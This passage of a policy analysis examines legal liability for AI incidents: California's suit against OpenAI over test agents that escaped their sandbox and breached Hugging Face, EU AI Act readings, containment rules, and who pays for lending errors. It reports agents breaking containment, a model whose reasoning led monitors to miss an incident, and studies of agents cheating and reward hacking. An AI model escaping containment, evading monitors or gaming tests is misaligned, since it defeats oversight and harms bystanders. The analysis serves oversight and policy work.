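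Because competitors had similar incidents, a lawsuit against OpenAI alone is a clumsy way to set a standard for the whole industry. A court order would bind OpenAI but not Anthropic, Meta or Irregular, although they would surely read it. The competitors' incidents don't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

OpenAI has a stronger answer to the allegation about missing safeguards, which is that a developer that leaves every safeguard on learns little about what someone could do with the model after removing them. Anthropic made the same choice in its tests and gave the same reason. But that reason only justifies switching off safeguards that would change the result. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't make the model worse at the task before somebody intervenes. OpenAI acknowledges that it wasn't running such monitors on the tests involved, and estimates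 that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The two sides also disagree about who noticed the attack first. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's August report says that its own security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and notified the company. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen some forbidden internet access and an agent using the unapproved message channel. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of this, and the tests resumed.

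Those early signs matter to the claim that the attack was foreseeable. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that the legal test is whether a company could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. On this view, a company can't defend itself by saying its agent behaved unpredictably, because it knew that agents do. Their argument draws mainly on negligence law, which the title of California's complaint doesn't mention, but a judge could find the reasoning useful in deciding whether OpenAI's conduct was unfair.

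### Why California used older laws

SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, had been in force for more than ten months when Bonta sued, but it isn't among the laws on the complaint's first page. It could still be part of the case, since the unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. The Associated Press, NPR and CyberScoop don't discuss its omission from that page in their reports of the filing.

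The text of SB 53 suggests some reasons for California to use older laws instead. Nobody has reported harm at Hugging Face that comes close to the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, and companies must report most incidents only if they have already caused a particular kind of harm. SB 53 also penalizes companies for breaking their published safety frameworks, which might have been relevant because California alleges that OpenAI ignored its internal policies. But the attorney general would have to show that those policies were part of the framework. A case under SB 53 would also lead mainly to civil penalties, while the older laws let him ask a judge to order changes to how OpenAI runs its tests.

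Under the older laws, Bonta also avoids an argument about definitions, because he doesn't have to prove how much compute went into the research model or whether anyone had released it. At a press conference that NPR covered, he stated the principle as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". That rule is about conduct and would apply equally to a company testing a car.

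The disadvantage is that OpenAI couldn't have looked up in advance which safeguards the law required. Neither statute specifies how well a sandbox must be sealed or how quickly staff must respond to an alert. If the case goes to judgment, a court will have to decide those questions afterward, while experts for each side disagree about what a careful laboratory would have done.

### The AI Act's exemption for research

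Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before they go on the market or into service. This lets developers experiment without first meeting rules written for finished products.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers read this exemption as covering the 2026 incidents. The incidents happened during tests, and some of the models never went on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

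Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which stays within the Act. The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A developer that meant to keep its test in a sandbox was not conducting such a trial, even if the sandbox failed.

The other reading starts from Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Some of the Act's duties plainly begin before release, such as the duty to notify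 the Commission that a model will pass the compute threshold.

The first reading fits the wording better for a research model that its developer never sells. Under that reading, "development" in Article 55 is still not redundant, because it can refer to the development of models that do reach the market. The second reading is more persuasive where a developer was testing a model that it already sold in the EU or was preparing to sell.

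Under the first reading, though, a developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use would oddly have no duty under this chapter to contain it, while a developer that sold a safer model would. Under the second reading, a test that goes wrong could lead to a fine, so developers may run fewer tests of dangerous abilities, and the public would learn less about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised a similar objection to using dangerous capabilities as a trigger.

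### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission hasn't said publicly which reading it prefers. On 9 October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information to providers of the most advanced models. The requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported five days later that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Constantin.

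On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This had not changed by 6 December, when Stanciuc described the report. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

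Timing may be another difficulty. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The duties had already applied for a year, but the companies could dispute whether the Commission may fine them for breaches before that date. The Commission would be less open to legal challenge if it examined how the companies contain their models now.

### Testing as a job with its own hazards

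Testing is a workflow role that comes before any role a customer would recognise. It combines conditions that are rare in ordinary use. The tester reduces the model's safeguards, tells the model to attack something and may give it a task with no solution. Anthropic adds that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles.

Testers also repeat the exercise many thousands of times. In its first review, Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, a laboratory would have about a 4% chance of at least one intrusion in 1,000 runs and about a 99% chance in 100,000. The real risk was less evenly spread, since four of the six runs used the same faulty test. Checking each test before repeating it is therefore more valuable.

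Aviation regulators already treat testing as a separate activity. A manufacturer must fly a new design before it can prove the design safe, so Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets it apply to the FAA for an experimental certificate before full certification. The application must state the purpose of the experiment, the estimated time or number of flights, and the areas where they will take place. Flight tests are allowed only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic, and experimental aircraft can't carry paying passengers.

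These rules protect people who have no connection with the aircraft, and they apply to whoever carries out the test. A similar rule for AI would cover Irregular and a government institute as well as the developer. Before starting, the tester would record the test's purpose, the number of runs and the systems the model may access, and show that the model can't reach any others.

Anthropic now asks for much of this from every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and the tester should confirm this before each evaluation. The tester should also check that the task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor the run so that it can end the exercise. These are Anthropic's conditions for its own partners, and another developer could ask for less. The industry's wider agreement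 with the White House on responsible development is not binding, according to NPR. After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called in a letter for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

Keeping tests away from people works less well for software. An aircraft that fails comes down within a limited distance, but an agent that reaches the internet can try to access any connected computer. An AI laboratory therefore needs a second barrier in case the first fails. Johnson describes testimony by the evaluation group METR that many developers rely on other AI systems to monitor the model under test. Such a monitor can share the model's mistakes. When Anthropic tried its new after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitors missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A block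 on outgoing network traffic doesn't depend on either system's reasoning, much as a broker's order limit applies regardless of which program chose the trade.

OpenAI has adopted another practice that resembles a trading control. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They don't have to find the cause first, which is what Knight Capital's technicians tried to do.

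A testing rule would still have to define which experiments it covers. Training compute alone would be a poor guide, because the same model is far less dangerous when summarising documents in a sandbox than when attacking practice machines. It might be better to apply the rule when the model can operate computers, the tester has reduced its safeguards, and the task involves breaking into something. That would cover all the incidents in the table without requiring a lender to file anything when it tries out its software on 50 old payslips.

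## One lending process under all the regimes

A rule about testing would protect bystanders such as Hugging Face, but not an applicant whose salary the lending software misreads. That software uses one model to extract figures from payslips, recommend approval or refusal, and check the recommendation. The table shows who would owe a duty for each of these jobs.

The table assumes that the lender is a bank making personal loans in every jurisdiction described so far, that a large developer trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that every law already passed is in force. The rules in the last three rows come from trading, aviation and car-making. No regulator applies them to lending, so they are included as analogies.

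| Regime | Extracting figures | Recommending | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bank guidance | No one | No one | No one |
| British senior managers regime | Lender's manager takes reasonable steps | Same | Same |
| American fair lending law | Lender, if its decisions discriminate | Same | Same |
| EU high-risk rules | Vendor and lender, because the figures feed the recommendation | Vendor as provider, lender as deployer | Vendor and lender, as part of the same system |
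| EU rules for general-purpose models | Developer documents the model and manages systemic risks | Same | Same |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Developer publishes its plans for catastrophic risk | Same | Same |
| Colorado's law | Probably vendor and lender, because the figures feed the recommendation | Vendor documents the tool; lender informs applicants | Vendor and lender, if the check can change the outcome |
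| Broker's order limits (by analogy) | No one | No one | Lender sets and controls a limit on approvals |
| Aircraft tool qualification (by analogy) | Lender needs strong evidence unless someone verifies the figures | Lender needs strong evidence unless someone verifies the recommendation | Lender needs less evidence while staff still review refusals |
| Car component standard (by analogy) | Vendor lists the payslip layouts it tested; lender compares them with its own | Vendor states its assumptions; lender verifies them | Vendor can't count the check as independent |

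The first row is empty because the federal agencies left generative AI out of their guidance. If the bank used a statistical scorecard to make the recommendation, the guidance would cover that step.

In the EU and Colorado, extraction carries duties only because its figures go straight into an automated recommendation. If the vendor sold the payslip reader by itself and the lender's staff made the decisions, the EU would probably treat the reader as a narrow procedural tool, and Colorado would probably treat it as one that organises information for a person to review. Staff could then refuse an applicant who earns 5,200 a month because the reader reported 2,500, and neither law would have required anyone to test the reader. An aircraft manufacturer would need as much evidence for extraction as for the recommendation if nobody compared the figures with the payslip.

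The check matters much more to engineers than to legislators. Under the EU and Colorado rules, the lender's duties are the same whether it treats the check as a convenience or relies on it to replace staff. In aviation, relying on it to replace another check would call for stronger evidence. A broker's regulator would also want a limit that the lender itself controls, and the lender doesn't control a check run by the vendor's model.

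A vendor might sell the check separately, for use on decisions staff have already made, and claim the EU's exemption for improving finished human work. The claim would fail if a regulator decided that comparing someone's income and debts with a lending policy amounts to profiling, because profiling rules out every exemption.

Colorado's law does the most for the individual applicant. The lender has to explain a refusal and, on request, tell the applicant what data it used and how to correct them. An applicant who saw a salary of 2,500 in the data would spot the mistake at once. Fair lending law would help less, because an error that affects applicants at random isn't discrimination.

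### Four changes

The next table shows, one change at a time, who would have to do something new under the main AI laws and the British regime. It omits the American bank guidance, which still doesn't cover the software, and fair lending law, under which the lender is responsible for discriminatory decisions in every case.

| Regime | Vendor swaps the model | Lender promotes the model from extracting to recommending | A flaw appears in a model that hundreds of lenders use | Developer causes harm while testing its next model |
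|---|---|---|---|---|
| British senior managers regime | Lender's manager | Lender's manager | Each lender's manager, separately | No one |
| EU high-risk rules | Vendor | Whoever becomes the provider, and the lender as deployer | Vendors correct their products; lenders report serious risks | No one |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | New model's developer gives the vendor documentation | No one | Developer, if its documentation is now wrong | Developer, on one reading of the Act |
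| State frontier laws | No one | No one | No one | Developer, if the incident meets a narrow definition |
| Colorado's law | Vendor tells the lender | Vendor and lender | Vendor announces any material update that fixes the flaw | No one |

**The vendor swaps the model.** Suppose the old model misread one payslip in 2,000 and the cheaper replacement misreads one in 500. A lender with 1,000 applications a day would go from one error every two days to two errors a day, with no visible change in the software. The EU rules come closest to requiring a test of the replacement, because the vendor must manage risks throughout the system's life. Colorado requires the vendor to announce the change, but neither the vendor nor the lender has to test the new model. A British manager can't respond to a swap that nobody mentions, so it would be reasonable for the manager to insist on a contract that requires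 advance notice.

Suppose the lender's software originally only extracted figures for loan officers, and the lender now lets the same model recommend decisions. The model hasn't changed, so its developer has no new obligations. In the EU, the other companies' obligations depend on which of them makes the change. If the vendor sells the lender a recommendation feature, the vendor is the provider. If the lender itself sets up the extraction product to make recommendations, the lender becomes the provider and has to document and assess a system that two other companies built. It may get little help if the vendor had ruled out that use.

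An aircraft manufacturer should repeat its hazard assessment when a system's role changes like this, as Boeing's extension of MCAS showed. An American bank has no equivalent duty for generative AI, although OCC examiners may give the software a higher priority because of its new role.

**A flaw appears in a model that hundreds of lenders use.** Each lender sees too few errors to recognise a pattern, like the 200 banks in the earlier example. Several companies may have to act, but each acts on what it knows about its own customers. A vendor can combine complaints from the lenders it supplies, but if ten vendors have built on the same model, each may see only a tenth of the errors.

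The developer could see the whole pattern if the vendors reported errors to it. It has to explain the model's limits to companies that build on it, so it would arguably have to correct its documentation once it knew about the errors. Its duty to report serious incidents concerns systemic risks, so it probably wouldn't cover misread payslips. Europe's supplier oversight isn't designed to find errors of this kind.

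**The developer causes harm while testing.** The lender and the vendor take no part in the test, so it makes sense that they have no duties. The developer's duties are uncertain, as the disputes over the 2026 intrusions show. Such an incident is weak evidence about how a released model reads payslips, especially if the developer had removed safeguards from a research model. A lender might still reasonably ask what the incident shows about the developer's controls.

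### Evidence on models and their surroundings

The model swap changes the model, while the promotion changes the model's job. How much attention each deserves depends partly on how much of the risk comes from the model and how much from its surroundings. Two sets of results from late 2026 deal with a related problem, AI agents that cheat on their tasks.

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the security company Gray Swan gave 20 models the same 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios covered 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was using and didn't report it. Cheating in this sense doesn't require an intention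 to deceive, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also uses the word without necessarily implying one.

Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% around the 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but they can't explain the large gap between the best and worst models. Models from the same company also varied a lot. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, well below Gemini 3.8 Flash, so knowing who trained a model isn't enough to predict how often it will cheat.

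Every model faced the same scenarios, so the average rates can't show how much one model's behaviour would change in a different setting. They also measure only one fault. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A lender might care more about that test, because an applicant could hide instructions in a bank statement. Neither test measures how accurately a model reads payslips.

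In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) mostly kept the model the same and changed what it could see. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass the test.

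In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The comparison shows that cheating clustered, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much agents influenced their neighbours. Vaid controlled the planted cheater, while the other cheating neighbours had made their own choices, perhaps for reasons that also applied to the agents next to them. Cheating also depended on the problem, since all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule.

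Vaid's smaller experiments are better evidence of cause because they changed one part of a shared record and compared the results. Adding a single cheat that the record marked as accepted raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

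Small changes in wording also affected how often agents cheated. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated. A vendor writes instructions like this, so it could increase the risk without changing the model.

Rejecting a cheat didn't always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats cheated too. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the others before then. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with such warnings and 30% without them.

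All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages wouldn't carry over to lending, though the mechanism might. Suppose the extraction step can't read a salary and copies the figure from the application form, and the check accepts it. If later runs can see that file, some models may start to use the same shortcut. A vendor that tested extraction and checking separately would miss this.

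*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under stricter instructions. A vendor that has tuned its instructions for one model therefore can't assume they will work on a replacement. The vendor needs to test the new model with the instructions, records and other steps that the product will use.

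### Risks that companies disclosed before an incident

Records of incidents could help show which companies are best placed to prevent harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and compared 1,901 of them with filings in which companies disclose important risks to American investors. It used the AI Act's definitions to identify who had provided or deployed each system.

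When the company had provided the system, its filings had already mentioned that type of risk in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% when it had both provided and deployed the system and 24% when it had only deployed it. The lender in the example would be in the last group. One explanation the study offers is that deployers rely on general warnings about defective products. These warnings can miss risks specific to AI, including changes a provider makes without telling its customers.

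These percentages measure disclosure, so they don't show which company was at fault or how often an underlying model causes trouble in another company's product. When Allmendinger and colleagues also counted suppliers of components such as general-purpose models, they found only 53 more incidents. But their comparison leaves out private companies that don't file with the SEC, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the comparison except Alphabet.

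The study found a stronger pattern in the kinds of harm that companies disclosed. Their filings mentioned the relevant risk, before or after the incident, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is most likely because companies disclose harms that could cost them money. They can't prove this because they didn't observe the costs, but it fits a long-standing economic argument about liability.

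### Who should pay for a wrong refusal

The economist Steven Shavell developed the standard version of that argument in the 1980s. Liability should give each party that can reduce harm a reason to do so, as long as its precautions cost less than the harm they prevent. He analysed, for example, accidents between drivers and pedestrians, where either can take more care. The same reasoning applies to two companies whose mistakes combine.

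Suppose the lender receives 250,000 applications a year and the model misreads one payslip in 2,000, making 125 errors a year. Suppose also that each error leads to a wrongful refusal, which costs the applicant $1,000 because the next lender charges more. The developer could train the model on the troublesome payslip layouts for $20,000 a year, which would prevent 60% of the errors. The lender could compare each extracted salary with the income stated on the application form and have staff check large differences. That would cost $10,000 a year and catch 60% of whatever errors remained.

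| Precautions taken | Wrongful refusals | Harm to applicants | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | $125,000 | $0 | $125,000 |
| Developer's only | 50 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| Lender's only | 50 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | 20 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

The total cost is lowest when both companies act. If the law charges only the lender, the lender will make the comparison, because spending $10,000 reduces the damages it pays by $75,000. The developer pays no damages, so it has no reason to spend $20,000 on training that would prevent another $30,000 of harm. If the law charges only the developer, the developer will train the model, but the lender will skip the $10,000 comparison, which would prevent another $30,000 of harm.

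Splitting the damages equally doesn't solve the problem. Once the lender makes the comparison, the developer's training would save $30,000 in damages, but the developer would keep only half of that, so it would still spend $20,000 to save $15,000.

A rule based on fault would work better. Suppose the developer pays for all the harm if it skips the training, and the lender pays otherwise. The developer will spend $20,000 to avoid a bill of at least $50,000. The lender, now responsible for the remaining errors, will spend $10,000 to save $30,000. Colorado's division of fault in discrimination cases could have a similar effect if courts assigned most of the fault to whichever company had skipped a cheap precaution. But that law usually doesn't cover a developer that doesn't know about the lending product.

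*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion by considering moral responsibility. Reed and colleagues object that putting the whole burden on one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. But under the economic argument, liability can change what a company knows. A developer that pays nothing for misread payslips has little reason to look for them, so its present ignorance isn't a good reason to excuse it.

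If the lender alone were liable, it would gain by paying the developer up to $30,000 for training that costs $20,000. But it has no contract with the developer and may not know that the fault exists. The training can also cost too much for one customer. If it cost $1 million and saved each of 200 lenders $30,000, it would prevent $6 million of harm, but no single lender would pay for it.

All these calculations assume that every applicant who suffers a loss receives compensation, which is unlikely when most don't know why the lender refused them. If only one in ten made a successful claim, a lender that did nothing would expect to pay $12,500 a year. The comparison would cost $10,000 and save only $7,500 in damages, so the lender would skip it. The developer would have even less reason to act. Notices like Colorado's could increase the number of claims by helping applicants find the error.

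Shavell recognised that the case for safety rules that apply before any harm occurs is stronger when injured people are unlikely to sue or a company couldn't pay the full damages. A regulator could require the lender to make the comparison. But the regulator would first have to find out what the comparison costs and how many errors it catches, and the lender is much better placed to measure both.
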